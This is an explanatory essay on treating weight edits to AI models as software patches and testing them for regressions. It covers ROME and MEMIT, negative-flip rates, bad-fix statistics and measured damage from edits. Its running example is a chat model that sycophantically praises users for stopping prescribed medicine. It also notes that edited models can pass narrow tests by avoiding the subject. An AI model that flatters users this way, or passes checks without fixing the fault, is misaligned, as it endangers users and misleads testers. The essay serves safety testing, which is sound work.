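# Treating Weight Edits to AI Models as Software Patches and Testing Them for Regressions

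## What a weight edit is and what counts as a regression

A weight edit is a deliberate change to the weights of a trained AI model, meant to alter one behaviour without affecting the others. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies those lists by tables of weights layer by layer, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. Changing the weights therefore changes what the model writes. Even a small model has hundreds of millions of weights, and nobody can say what most of them do individually.

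Developers edit a model's weights for much the same reason that programmers patch software. The product is in use, it does something wrong, and building a new one would take too long. A patch can also break something that worked before, and programmers call this new failure a regression.

The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2021) turned this likeness into a proposal in *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software*. Raffel complained that most released models stayed frozen until a better one replaced them, while programmers kept improving Python through thousands of small fixes. Raffel wanted models to have patches that take little data to send, ways to merge them, test suites and version numbers. A "patch release" would change only a small part of a model's weights and guarantee no significant loss on the tasks the model supports. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues,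 2023) later introduced a version-control system for weights. Raffel's shorter version of the essay, *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, adds a caveat from the software engineer Christian Kästner that testers have to ask whether a model is "acceptable", because they can rarely establish that it is "correct".

A chat model might congratulate users on listening to their bodies when they say they have stopped taking prescribed medicine. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Its developer might want to edit the weights so that the model urges these users to see their doctor instead. This would be a safety edit, a weight edit whose purpose is to remove or reduce a harmful behaviour.

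### Ways of changing the weights

The most precise methods first locate the weights that matter and then rewrite them. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did this for single facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They scrambled the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which ones brought "Seattle" back. The states that mattered most were in the middle layers, at the last fragment of the subject's name. Their editing method, ROME, treats one matrix in such a layer as a lookup table that takes in a list of numbers representing the Space Needle (the key) and returns a list representing what the model recalls about it (the value). To change the answer to "Paris", ROME computes the key, searches for a value that makes the model give that answer,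 and changes the matrix so that the key returns the new value while other stored pairs change as little as possible.

The same group extended the idea to thousands of facts at once with MEMIT, described in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022). MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, six in the model GPT-J. ROME forces the new key to return exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT finds the best compromise across all the new and old facts, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains.

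Short, targeted fine-tuning is the older alternative. The developer trains the model a little further on examples of the wanted behaviour, and the training procedure determines which weights move and by how much. Fine-tuning can fit the examples too closely. When Meng, Bau and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL on individual facts, the model gave the new answer 99.6% of the time when prompted with the original wording and 82.1% of the time when prompted with a paraphrase. When they capped how far each weight could move, the figures fell to 92.3% and 47.2%. Some methods further process the changes that fine-tuning produces. *HiEdit* (2026) trains small auxiliary networks to improve the adjustments that fine-tuning would make. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes a model twice, once towards a trait and once towards its opposite, and subtracts one set of changes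 from the other. Its test traits include sycophancy, so it would be a natural candidate for the medicine case.

An adapter is a small trainable addition to a model whose original weights stay fixed. LoRA, the common low-rank kind, multiplies a tall, narrow matrix B by a short, wide matrix A and adds the product BA to a weight matrix W. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and the rank is 4, the developer trains 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The developer can ship BA as a separate file or add it to W permanently. The outputs are the same either way, apart from rounding, so a tester should treat a low-rank adapter as a weight edit.

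Language models have recently begun to write edits themselves. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that tends to repeat itself endlessly. Astra traced the loops to two layers and changed 131,072 weights there, 0.016% of the total. The small model's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that the edit removed an obstacle but added no mathematical ability. The score reached 48.1% when Astra had a budget of 50 trial runs of the small model but only 14.1% when it had 25, and there was a single attempt at each budget. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit which improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding. If so, a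 fluent explanation of why an edit works is weak evidence about the edit's other effects.

Several other remedies leave the weights unchanged. A system prompt is an instruction that the developer places before every conversation, and an output filter is a separate program that screens the answers. Activation steering adds numbers to the model's internal states while it runs. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "patch" that also leaves the weights unchanged. It consists of 50 learned lists of numbers that the vendor puts in front of the user's text. In tests of toxic output, this prefix did much better than the instruction "Generate safe responses", which brought only marginal gains. Any of these remedies can cause regressions too, and most of the tests for an edited model would apply to them.

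### What a rank-one edit does to other inputs

ROME's change to a matrix has a simple form, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes as a column of numbers u times a row of numbers vᵀ. The new matrix is

W′ = W + uvᵀ

and for an input x the new output is

W′x = Wx + u(v·x).

Here v·x is the number you get by multiplying the entries of v and x pairwise and adding the results. The edit shifts each output along the direction u by an amount that depends on how much x overlaps with v. Only inputs orthogonal to v, meaning those with v·x = 0, keep exactly the same output.

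In a toy version of the medicine case, an input has three entries, for "gave something up", "prescribed medicine" and "cooking", and the matrix W produces two scores, one for praising the user and one for urging a visit to the doctor. The higher score determines the response. Let the praise row of W be (2, 0, 1) and the doctor row be (0, 1, 0). The edit uses u = (−3, 3), which lowers the praise score and raises the doctor score, and v = (½, ½, 0), which points in the direction of an input with both "gave something up" and "prescribed medicine".

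| The user says they… | x | v·x | Praise and doctor scores before | Scores after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| stopped their prescribed medicine | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 and 1 | −1 and 4 |
| gave up smoking | (1, 0, 0) | ½ | 2 and 0 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| take a prescribed medicine | (0, 1, 0) | ½ | 0 and 1 | −1.5 and 2.5 |
| cooked their first meal | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

The edit fixes the fault, but the model now tells the ex-smoker to see a doctor instead of congratulating them, which is a regression. For the user who takes medicine, the scores change just as much, but the highest-scoring response stays the same, so nobody would notice.

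Whatever v we choose, the edit will affect at least one of the two neighbours. The input for stopping medicine is the sum of the inputs for giving up smoking and for taking medicine, so if v overlaps with the sum, it must overlap with at least one of the parts. A weaker edit helps here. With u = (−1, 1), the model still urges the first user to see a doctor, by 2 to 1, and still praises the ex-smoker, by 1.5 to 0.5. In *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) varied the strength of edits to image-recognition models in this way and found that as accuracy on the edited task rose, accuracy on the original task generally fell.

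Real matrices have thousands of columns, and almost no real input is exactly orthogonal to v. ROME limits the damage by computing v from both the new key and statistics on the keys the layer usually receives, so that v points away from common keys. Meng, Bau and colleagues estimated those statistics from Wikipedia text, so the protection presumably works less well for conversations unlike that text. Later layers process the altered output and can shrink or amplify the change.

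The plainest difference between a weight edit and a code patch is that a programmer can put a code fix inside an "if" statement, so inputs that fail the condition never reach the new code. An edited matrix has no such condition, so the model multiplies by it on every input.

### Coverage and disruption

Software researchers have an exact way of saying what makes a fix bad. In 2010 Gu, Barr and colleagues, in *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, described a program as a function from inputs to outputs and a bug as the violation of some stated condition. Their definitions come down to three sets of inputs:

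- T, the fault-triggering inputs, on which the old program violates the condition;
- H, the inputs in T that the fixed program handles correctly;
- D, the inputs outside T on which the fix makes the program's behaviour wrong.

Coverage is the share of T that H fills, calculated as the size of H divided by the size of T. Disruption is the set D. An ideal fix has H = T and an empty D.

Their example comes from Rhino, a program that runs JavaScript code but did not support one of the language's features. The first fix failed on coverage because it excluded one kind of function call, and the programmer admitted in a comment to having "no idea what to do" about it. The second fix handled every triggering input but was disruptive because it failed the regression tests. The third fix, made within three months of the first, handled every triggering input and passed the regression tests.

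For the medicine edit, T contains every conversation in which a user reports stopping prescribed medicine on their own initiative and the unedited model praises them. The user may say it in slang or in Portuguese, forty messages into a chat about something else, or on behalf of an elderly parent. D might include the conversation with the ex-smoker, or one in which the edited model lectures a patient who finished a course of antibiotics as prescribed. Conversations in which the unedited model already recommends seeing a doctor are outside T, and if the edit makes one of them worse, that conversation belongs to D.

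These definitions are harder to apply to a language model. Gu and colleagues could express a bug as a condition for a computer to check, but here a person has to decide whether a user who stopped on a doctor's advice belongs in T, and what a good answer to that user looks like. A model that samples its words may also praise a user on one run and warn the same user on the next, so an input belongs to T only with some probability. Gu and colleagues' formula for D also counts every input outside T that the fixed program gets wrong, including those the old program already got wrong, although their text makes clear that they mean only new bugs. This difference hardly matters for a program with few bugs, but language models get many things wrong, and a tester who forgot to subtract the old errors would blame the edit for all of them.

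Researchers who edit models have their own terms for nearly the same ideas. Suppose an edit is meant to make a model believe that Michael Jordan plays baseball, an example from the MEMIT paper. Efficacy measures whether the model completes the edited sentence with "baseball", and generalization measures whether it gives the same answer when the prompt is "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" Both estimate coverage by sampling from T, efficacy at the edited prompt itself and generalization at prompts close to it. Locality, which the MEMIT paper calls specificity, measures disruption by sampling outside T, for example by checking whether the model still gives its old answer for Kobe Bryant. The paper also measures fluency, because the other measures can miss a model that has started repeating itself, as in "baseball baseball baseball".

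These samples are usually narrow. A paraphrase of one sentence is very different from a forty-message chat. Yet even good results show a gap between efficacy and generalization. After Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J, the model correctly answered 96.7% of the original prompts and 89.7% of the paraphrases.

### Negative flips

In the same experiment, the model's accuracy on unrelated facts went from 27.0% before the edits to 26.6% after them. The edits could still have changed many answers, because the difference in accuracy shows only the net change. Accuracy would fall by 0.4 points if 0.4% of the items went from right to wrong and none went the other way, but also if 5.4% went from right to wrong and 5.0% from wrong to right.

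To separate these cases a tester compares the two models item by item. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the term negative flip for an item that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. With the unedited model as the old one,

negative flip rate = (items the unedited model gets right and the edited model gets wrong) ÷ (items the unedited model gets right).

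Published regression rates use different denominators. Yan and colleagues divide by all the items in the test, as does *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021). Other papers, like the formula here, divide by the items the old model got right, which gives the chance that something that used to work has stopped working. Dividing a rate over all items by the old model's accuracy converts it to a rate over those items. Yan and colleagues trained one image classifier twice from different random starting points. Both versions scored 78.3%, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those disagreements are negative flips, the rate is 5.2% of all images and 6.6% of the images the first version got right. For a model that starts at 27% accuracy, the second figure would be almost four times the first.

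Xie and colleagues found the same effect in language tasks. They retrained BERT, a small language model, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. On four tasks, average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point, but between 2.3% and 4.2% of all items flipped from right to wrong. A weight edit starts from the finished model and leaves most of its weights in place, so these figures do not predict how many flips an edit will cause. They do show that a steady average does not prove that nothing broke.

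Every negative flip outside the target behaviour is a member of D that the tester sampled, so the negative flip rate depends heavily on which items are in the test. The toy edit's rate would be zero on a thousand questions about cooking and 100% on a thousand messages from people who have just given up smoking.

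## How often software fixes introduce new bugs

Before testing a weight edit, a developer would like to know how likely it is to break something. Software researchers have long studied this question for code fixes, and their estimates range from under 1% to more than 50%. Much of this range comes from differences in what researchers count as a bad fix and the total they divide by, so a rate means little without knowing both.

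### Ways of counting bad fixes

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, 39% of fixes were incorrect. These rates are shares of fixes, which is what someone planning an edit needs. But bugs that survive until after release are probably harder to fix than average, so the rates may overstate how often fixes in general are incorrect.

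Gu and colleagues, who defined coverage and disruption, divided by the number of bugs instead. They looked for bugs that programmers had closed and later reopened, and read the comments to see whether a bad fix was the reason. In the Apache database they counted 1,977 bad fixes and 830 duplicate reports of them among 31,201 bugs, or 9%. Without the duplicates, the figure is 6.3%. The method misses some bad fixes, because a user who finds that a fix broke something else may well file a new bug report instead of reopening the old one. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they undercount and cannot say by how much.

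Security researchers have better records, because each publicly disclosed vulnerability gets an identifier that later patches can mention. For *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), Li and Paxson collected fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects, then searched each project's history for other commits (recorded changes to the code) that mentioned the same vulnerability or the first fix. They found more than one commit for 22.0% of the vulnerabilities. Some developers had merely split a fix into pieces, so Li and Paxson excluded cases where all the commits came within 24 hours. That left 440 vulnerabilities, 14.2% of the total.

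They read 50 of these, chosen at random. In 26 the first fix was incomplete, leaving the vulnerability in place, and in 17 it was regressive, introducing new errors. Scaled up to the whole collection, this gives about 7% incomplete and 5% regressive. With only 50 cases, sampling error alone means the regressive rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 7%. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a combined rate of 12%, apparently the sum of the two. But four of the 50 fixes were both incomplete and regressive, so the share of the whole collection with at least one defect is about 11%.

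Developers took a median of 181.5 days to correct the incomplete fixes and 33 days to correct the regressive ones. A likely reason is that a regression annoys people who had no complaint before, whereas an incomplete fix leaves users no worse off unless an attacker finds the remaining hole. One Linux security fix that Liu and colleagues describe cleared the same variable twice and left the neighbouring one uncleared, and nobody noticed for 1,564 days. The developer of the medicine edit should likewise expect to learn of regressions sooner than of gaps in the fix. Ex-smokers will complain about being sent to a doctor, but a user whom the model still praises, in Portuguese, for stopping their tablets has no reason to think anything is wrong.

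Qi, Li and Wang (2026) found much lower rates in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* Of 25,113 vulnerabilities, 641 (2.6%) had an incomplete first fix and 119 (0.5%) had a fix that introduced a bug. They counted only the patches listed in the US National Vulnerability Database, which often omits later ones. When Li and Paxson searched project histories as well as the database, the share of vulnerabilities with several commits rose from 11.5% to 22.0%. Qi and colleagues' rate of incomplete fixes would have been even lower if they had left out those that developers completed within a day, as Li and Paxson did. These make up 336 of the 518 incomplete fixes for which Qi and colleagues give a time.

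In *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, Purushothaman and Perry tested a consultant's claim that half of all one-line changes are wrong. They used the change history of a subsystem of Lucent's 5ESS telephone switch, with nearly 2 million lines of code and 72,258 records of changes to files. They counted a change as an error if somebody later changed the same lines to fix a bug. On this measure, under 4% of one-line changes were errors, but roughly 40% of bug fixes introduced another bug.

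The 40% depends on the assumption that a later fix to the same lines proves the earlier one wrong, but the later fix may have dealt with a bug that was there all along. Purushothaman and Perry raise this objection and dismiss it after looking at some sample data. A more serious problem is that the 40% seems to leave out every fix that nobody touched afterwards, because it comes from a chart of changes whose lines were changed again. If programmers had returned to only half of the fixes, the rate among all fixes would be 20%. Their method also biases the rate downwards, because it misses any error that a change caused elsewhere in the program.

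Many later studies trace bugs in a similar way, using a procedure called SZZ after its inventors' initials. SZZ starts from a bug fix, finds the lines that the fix changed, and identifies the commit that last wrote them as the source of the bug. According to *ApacheJIT* (2022), a collection of commits for training programs that predict bugs, SZZ tends to flag many commits that didn't introduce a bug, and strict filters against this miss some that did. Even with careful labels, the measured rate depends on which changes are counted. In *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019), the share of changes that introduced a bug in the median project was 5.2% of all commits, 8.1% of commits that touched the product's own Java code, and 2.5% of changes to single files.

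Firefox's developers record which change caused which bug, so such tracing is unnecessary. In *RippleGUItester*, Su, Pradel and Chen (2026) examined 97,347 changes that Firefox accepted between May 2019 and January 2025 and found that 11,910 of them (12.2%) introduced bugs. They call this a conservative estimate because some bugs remain undiscovered and others aren't linked to their cause. The figure covers new features and code cleanup as well as fixes.

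*Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (2020) examined fixes to the code that builds and trains neural networks, not changes to their weights. Researchers took 100 random fixes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and checked the replies for signs of new problems. They found that 29% of the fixes introduced a new bug. The rate may be so high because an answer on Stack Overflow does not have to pass a project's tests or code review.

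### Chains of regressions

The fix for a regression can cause another regression. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in the driver for Intel graphics chips. A commit meant to work around faulty start-up software led to crashes. The fix for the crashes failed to work out the size of a memory table on an older chipset, and the fix for that introduced a third bug. The driver's main developer wrote of wanting to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". The last repair came 290 days after the first report.

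Xiao and colleagues collected 1,579 Linux regressions and the commits that caused or fixed them. Of 1,542 fixing commits, 60 (3.9%) also introduced another regression in the collection. The true rate is surely higher, because for 451 of the regressions they had only the commit that caused the bug or only the commit that fixed it, so they could not trace every chain in which fixing one bug introduced the next. In the one Linux version for which they compared fixing times, a bug on a chain took about 2.4 times as long to fix as an isolated one. In 71% of the chains the first bug was the hardest to fix, so difficulty in fixing a bug is a warning that the fix may introduce another.

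Linux developers habitually add a "Fixes" line to a patch to name the commit that introduced the bug. In *Mitigating Security Risks in Linux with KLAUS*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2023) used these lines to find incorrect patches, which they defined as patches that fixed an earlier commit and then needed fixing by a later patch. They found 3,706 between 2012 and 2022. The longest chains linked by these lines had six commits, and the slowest of these took 1,115 days to complete.

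Correcting one weight edit with another could start a similar chain, in which each fix introduces a new fault. Reverting to the unedited model ends the chain but brings back the original fault.

### Patches written by AI

Language models now write code patches as well as weight edits, and the first large test of their security patches went badly. For 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), researchers at the password-manager company asked OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to fix six recent vulnerabilities. Each model made 540 attempts at each one. The researchers threw out 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the real fix, and sorted the remaining 6,080:

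- 26.0% closed the vulnerability and left the program's other behaviour alone.
- 20.1% closed it but changed unrelated behaviour, for instance by rejecting valid inputs along with malicious ones.
- 53.9% left it open, introduced a new vulnerability, or did both.

The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%. CyberScoop reported 47%, which is close to the sum of the first two groups, so that figure seems to include patches that disturbed something else.

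More than a third of the patches that closed the vulnerability were also fragile, because they blocked access to the dangerous code but left it in place. In one program, the models often neutralised certain characters in the user's text before it reached an unsafe component, instead of replacing the component, which was the proper fix. Such a patch stops the known attack, but a differently worded one may still get through. A safety edit tuned on a fixed list of prompts can fail the same way.

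These rates do not apply to AI-written patches in general. 1Password chose vulnerabilities whose fixes needed changes in several places, results varied widely among the six, and the models ran with default settings and cost limits, which critics said had reduced their performance. The patches were also first drafts, while Yin and colleagues studied fixes that had already reached users after whatever testing and review the projects gave them. The difference between 53.9% and 24.4% therefore does not show that the models are twice as bad as people.

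### The rates side by side

| Study | Where | What counted as bad | Divided by | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yin and colleagues | Four operating systems | Incorrect fix that affected users | Sampled fixes for post-release bugs | At least 14.8% to 24.4% |
| Gu and colleagues | Apache projects | Bug reopened because of a bad fix, plus duplicates | 31,201 bugs | 9% |
| Li and Paxson | 682 open-source projects | Incomplete fix; regressive fix | 3,094 vulnerabilities | About 7%; about 5% |
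| Qi and colleagues | Open-source projects | The same, if the database lists a later patch | 25,113 vulnerabilities | 2.6%; 0.5% |
| Purushothaman and Perry | Telephone switch | Later bug fix to the same lines | One-line changes | Under 4% |
| Purushothaman and Perry | Telephone switch | Later bug fix to the same lines | Bug fixes, apparently only those whose lines changed again | Roughly 40% |
| Su and colleagues | Firefox | Developers linked a new bug to the change | 97,347 changes of all kinds | 12.2% |
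| Xiao and colleagues | Linux | Fix caused another recorded regression | 1,542 fixes for regressions | 3.9% |
| *Repairing Deep Neural Networks* | Stack Overflow | Replies revealed a new bug | 100 sampled fixes | 29% |
| 1Password | Six vulnerabilities | Vulnerability left open, new one added, or both | 6,080 AI-written drafts | 53.9% |

These differences are easy to miss. Li and Paxson compare their results with Gu and colleagues' 9% and describe that figure as a share of bug fixes, but Gu and colleagues divided by all the bugs in the database.

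The regressive rate is the closest match to the chance that a weight edit breaks something that worked, and Li and Paxson's 5% is the clearest estimate of that rate. Most of the other rates include incomplete fixes as well as regressions. Nearly all the figures from real projects are also too low, because a bad fix is counted only if somebody noticed it and left a record that researchers can find.

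### Which causes carry over to weight edits

A rate borrowed from software is useful only if the things that make code fixes go wrong also make weight edits go wrong.

Size is the best documented of these. On the telephone switch, the error rate rose from under 4% for one-line changes to nearly 50% for changes of more than 500 lines. But a small code change is safer largely because most inputs never reach it, which isn't true of an edited matrix. An edit to 0.016% of a model's weights, like the one GPT-6 Astra made to Qwen3.5-0.8B, therefore can't be assumed to be as safe as a one-line change. There is also no agreed unit for the size of a weight edit. A rank-one edit to a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix can alter a million weights, yet it can be written down with 2,000 numbers. How much the edit changes the outputs is probably a better measure. In the toy medicine case, the weaker edit changed exactly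 the same weights as the stronger one but did not disturb the result for the ex-smoker. Even in code, small changes can do great harm. Purushothaman and Perry recall an error that cost a company 1.6 billion dollars after somebody changed a single character.

The effect of not knowing the code is harder to judge. In Yin and colleagues' sample, developers who had never touched the files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes. This does not show that newcomers do worse, because they may have written as large a share of the correct ones. Qi and colleagues found that when a first patch introduced a new vulnerability, the person who committed that patch was almost always highly experienced. 1Password's test gives better evidence, because the same models patched the same programs with better or worse information. The share of clean patches was 31% with carefully checked guidance and 15% with wrong information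 about the cause or the remedy. Liu and colleagues studied 26 incomplete Linux fixes and also list being misled by the symptoms of a crash as one of three root causes.

Editing weights also depends on a diagnosis, since a method such as ROME has to be applied to a particular layer. Nobody knows a model's weights as well as a veteran programmer knows a file, so everyone who edits a model is in that sense a newcomer. The 31% figure also shows that a correct diagnosis is far from enough.

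Bugs involving shared state, which is data that several parts of a program read and change, are the most directly relevant to weight edits. Wu and colleagues give an example from the Linux code for short-range wireless devices. The program counts how many connections are using a device and frees the device's memory when the count reaches zero. In one situation the code didn't lower the count, so the memory was never freed. A patch lowered the count there, but closing the connection lowered it too, so the program could free the memory while a second connection still needed it, and then free it again. The original bug wasted memory, but attackers could exploit the new one. It stayed in Linux for almost two months, and a test that only repeated the original fault would not have caught it.

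Wu and colleagues examined 182 incorrect patches and concluded that the new bugs came from changes in how the program reads and writes its variables. Their category includes any added, removed or altered read or write, and even a change in the conditions under which one happens. Most patches make a change of this kind, so the finding is less striking than it sounds. Such changes can still introduce bugs, though. For example, when Firefox developers restored a missing scrollbar on the Settings page, the search box began to jump whenever a search found nothing.

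A programmer who changes a shared counter can search for every place that uses it, but an edited weight matrix is used in every conversation. This suggests that fixes for concurrency bugs, which have a 39% failure rate, may be a closer comparison for weight edits than fixes for ordinary bugs, though nobody has shown that the same rate applies to weight edits.

There is little evidence on how time pressure affects fixes. Qi and colleagues name the pressure to respond quickly as one reason why vulnerabilities need several patches, and Gu and colleagues describe programmers as usually "hurried and overburdened", but neither group compared hurried fixes with unhurried ones. A company whose model is giving dangerous medical advice will be in a hurry, but it can do what software vendors sometimes do and release a crude workaround before the proper fix. When attackers could upload harmful files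 to the teaching platform Chamilo, its developers first blocked direct access to the upload folders and took another 16 days to filter the files properly. An output filter could similarly give the company time to work on a weight edit.

Weight edits have some advantages over software patches. A developer can turn an edit's strength up or down, which is impossible with most code changes, and can make many candidate edits with little effort and keep the best one. Ignorance and shared state suggest that weight edits introduce new bugs at a higher rate than software fixes, while these advantages suggest a lower rate. Software studies can't show which effect is larger, so it is safer to use a range of rates in the calculations than a single one.

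### The risk that remains after testing

A reasonable range for the share of fixes that introduce new bugs is 5% to 24%, with 15% as a middle value. The low end is Li and Paxson's estimate for regressive fixes, and the high end is the top of Yin and colleagues' range. The 15% and 24% figures include incomplete fixes, so they err on the high side.

Suppose 15% of edits cause a regression and the tests catch 80% of those. Out of 1,000 edits, 150 cause a regression. The tests catch 120 of them and miss 30. The other 850 edits are fine and pass. So 880 edits pass, and 30 of those, or 3.4%, carry a regression. In general, if r is the share of edits that cause a regression and c is the share of those that the tests catch,

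chance that an edit which passes carries a regression = r(1 − c) ÷ (1 − rc).

| Edits that cause a regression | Tests catch 50% | Tests catch 80% | Tests catch 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 15% | 8.1% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| 24% | 13.6% | 5.9% | 1.6% |

The formula assumes that the tests never reject a good edit. If they wrongly reject one good edit in ten, the 3.4% becomes 3.8%. The quality of the tests matters more than the exact starting rate. If the tests catch 80% of regressions, the risk ranges from 1.0% to 5.9% as the starting rate goes from 5% to 24%. With the starting rate fixed at 15%, raising the catch rate from 50% to 95% lowers the risk from 8.1% to 0.9%.

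This formula needs the share of edits that are bad before testing, but most of the field studies measured software fixes that had already been through some testing. Firefox's 12.2%, for example, is the share of bad changes among those that had passed its automated tests and code review. If those checks caught 80% of the bad changes, which is only a guess, then about 41% of the changes were bad to begin with. A developer who tests an edit about as thoroughly as Firefox tests a code change should therefore treat 12% as the risk that remains after testing, not as a starting rate that the tests will reduce to 3%. The lower figures in the table apply only if the developer runs the tests in addition to checks as good as those the software projects used.

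The word "regression" also needs a stricter meaning here than it has for single test items. Software researchers counted a fix as bad when it caused a problem that someone reported or repaired. An edited language model will almost certainly give a worse answer to at least one of the millions of questions people might ask it. If any worse answer counted as a regression, r would be close to 100% and the formula would be useless. Before using the formula, the developer has to decide which regressions would be serious enough to withdraw or redo the edit, and then estimate r and c for those alone.

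## What weight edits have been found to break

Regression rates from software patches give a developer a first guess at the risk. Researchers have also measured the damage directly by editing neural networks. Most of these edits corrected facts, updated a model's knowledge of programming or repaired a decision rule. They are easier to judge than edits aimed at harmful behaviour because each test question has a known right answer.

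### Edits to facts

The first broad tests of factual edits appeared in 2024, and the results were poor. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used four methods to edit GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-weight versions of LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2. They then tested each model on eight tasks unrelated to the edited facts, such as school mathematics and summarising chats. One method, KN, which adjusts the individual neurons that seem to express a fact, drove scores on every task to nearly zero after a single edit, although it changed less than 1% of the weights. With ROME, scores fluctuated and drifted downwards as edits accumulated. With MEMIT and another method, MEND, which can both insert many facts in one operation, scores mostly fell as the number of facts grew.

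*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined how many edits it takes to damage a model. On Llama-2 7B, most methods left general benchmark scores intact for up to about 20 edits. KN failed before the tenth edit, while PMET, a variant of MEMIT, still worked after hundreds. (The paper is inconsistent about MEND, listing it once among the methods that degrade the model and once among those that don't.) After 10,000 sequential edits, the models answered every question with an empty string or random characters. Tests of truthfulness and of recognising toxic text also showed some harm after a few dozen factual edits, although none of the edits concerned either. Larger models lost ability more slowly under ROME, but size made no clear difference under MEMIT.

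The damage was spread fairly evenly across abilities, so almost any general benchmark will reveal it. Neither group counted negative flips, so the findings are less reassuring about the first 20 edits than they look.

Gu, Xu and colleagues blamed the damage on editing methods that changed the weights more than the new facts required, and so fitted the model too closely to those facts. Their remedy, RECT, trims an edit before applying it. It divides each proposed change by the weight it would alter, keeps the changes with the largest ratios and sets the rest to zero. An increase of 0.01 would probably be kept if the weight were 0.01, because it would double the weight, but dropped if the weight were 1.00. Trimmed edits kept over 94% of their success on the target facts and did much less harm elsewhere.

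### Edits to knowledge of code

Edits to a model's knowledge of code can be tested more strictly than edits to facts, because a computer can run what the model writes. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) invented changes to 140 Python functions, so that no model could have learned them in training. One change renamed the function `tuple` to `create_tuple`, and another swapped the two arguments of `isinstance`. The researchers edited three code-writing models of about 7 billion weights each to use the new versions, and ran the models' programs in a version of Python that included the changes. A model passed a problem if any of its five attempts worked.

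Many of the passes had little to do with the edit. On problems where the unedited model had relied on the function, the three gentlest methods passed 34% to 48%, but the model used the changed version correctly in only 13% to 19%. In the other passes, it avoided the function and solved the problem another way. On a small set of problems that could not be solved without the function, no method passed more than 20%, and MEMIT passed none.

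The medicine edit could appear to succeed in the same way. If the edited model changes the subject whenever somebody mentions tablets, it will never again praise a user for stopping them, so a target test that only looks for praise would pass it.

Chhetri and colleagues also tested the edited models on problems that used none of the changed functions. The unedited models had passed all of these problems, so the share that the edited models failed is a negative flip rate.

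| Method | How it works | Unrelated problems lost after one edit | After successive edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRACE | Stores corrections outside the weights | 11% | 11% |
| A-GRACE | GRACE with a trained matching step | 12% | 68% |
| FT-L | Fine-tunes a few weights, with a cap on each change | 13% | 64% |
| MALMEN | Trains an auxiliary network to compute the edit | 34% | 100% |
| PMET | Locates and rewrites weights | 42% | 100% |
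| ROME | Locates and rewrites weights | 48% | 100% |
| MEMIT | Locates and rewrites weights | 51% | 100% |

Some of the loss may be due to chance. If the researchers chose problems that the unedited model had passed once, the same model might fail some of them on a second run. GRACE lost 11% after one edit and still 11% after many, which hints at this. Running the unedited models twice would have shown whether chance played a part. But chance can hardly explain losses of 42% to 51% on unrelated problems, which are large enough to count those edits as failures.

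The averages also hide large differences between models. A single MEMIT edit made CodeQwen fail 19% of the unrelated problems and DeepSeek-Coder fail 72%, although the two models are about the same size. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that does little damage to one model will do little to another.

GRACE causes little disruption partly because it rarely changes the model's output. It leaves the weights alone and applies a correction from a table only when the model's internal state is close to a stored one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing for LLMs4Code*, found that GRACE disturbed unrelated requests less than any other method they tried. But when they reworded the request that the edit was meant to fix, GRACE almost never produced the correction. A-GRACE, their improved version, produced it 77% of the time on the same code-writing test. A tester therefore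 has to consider disruption of unrelated requests together with success on reworded ones.

### Edits to a network with a written rule

The cleanest count of broken decisions comes from networks far smaller than any language model. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained networks to screen requests for radiotherapy plans. Each request sets dose goals for the tumour and for nearby organs, and some combinations are impossible to meet. The network reads eight numbers and either sends the request to automated planning or escalates it to a physicist. A written protocol requires escalation if any of four things is true:

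- the lowest dose wanted for the tumour region is above the highest dose allowed there;
- too much of the jawbone lies inside the tumour region for the jaw's own dose limit to hold;
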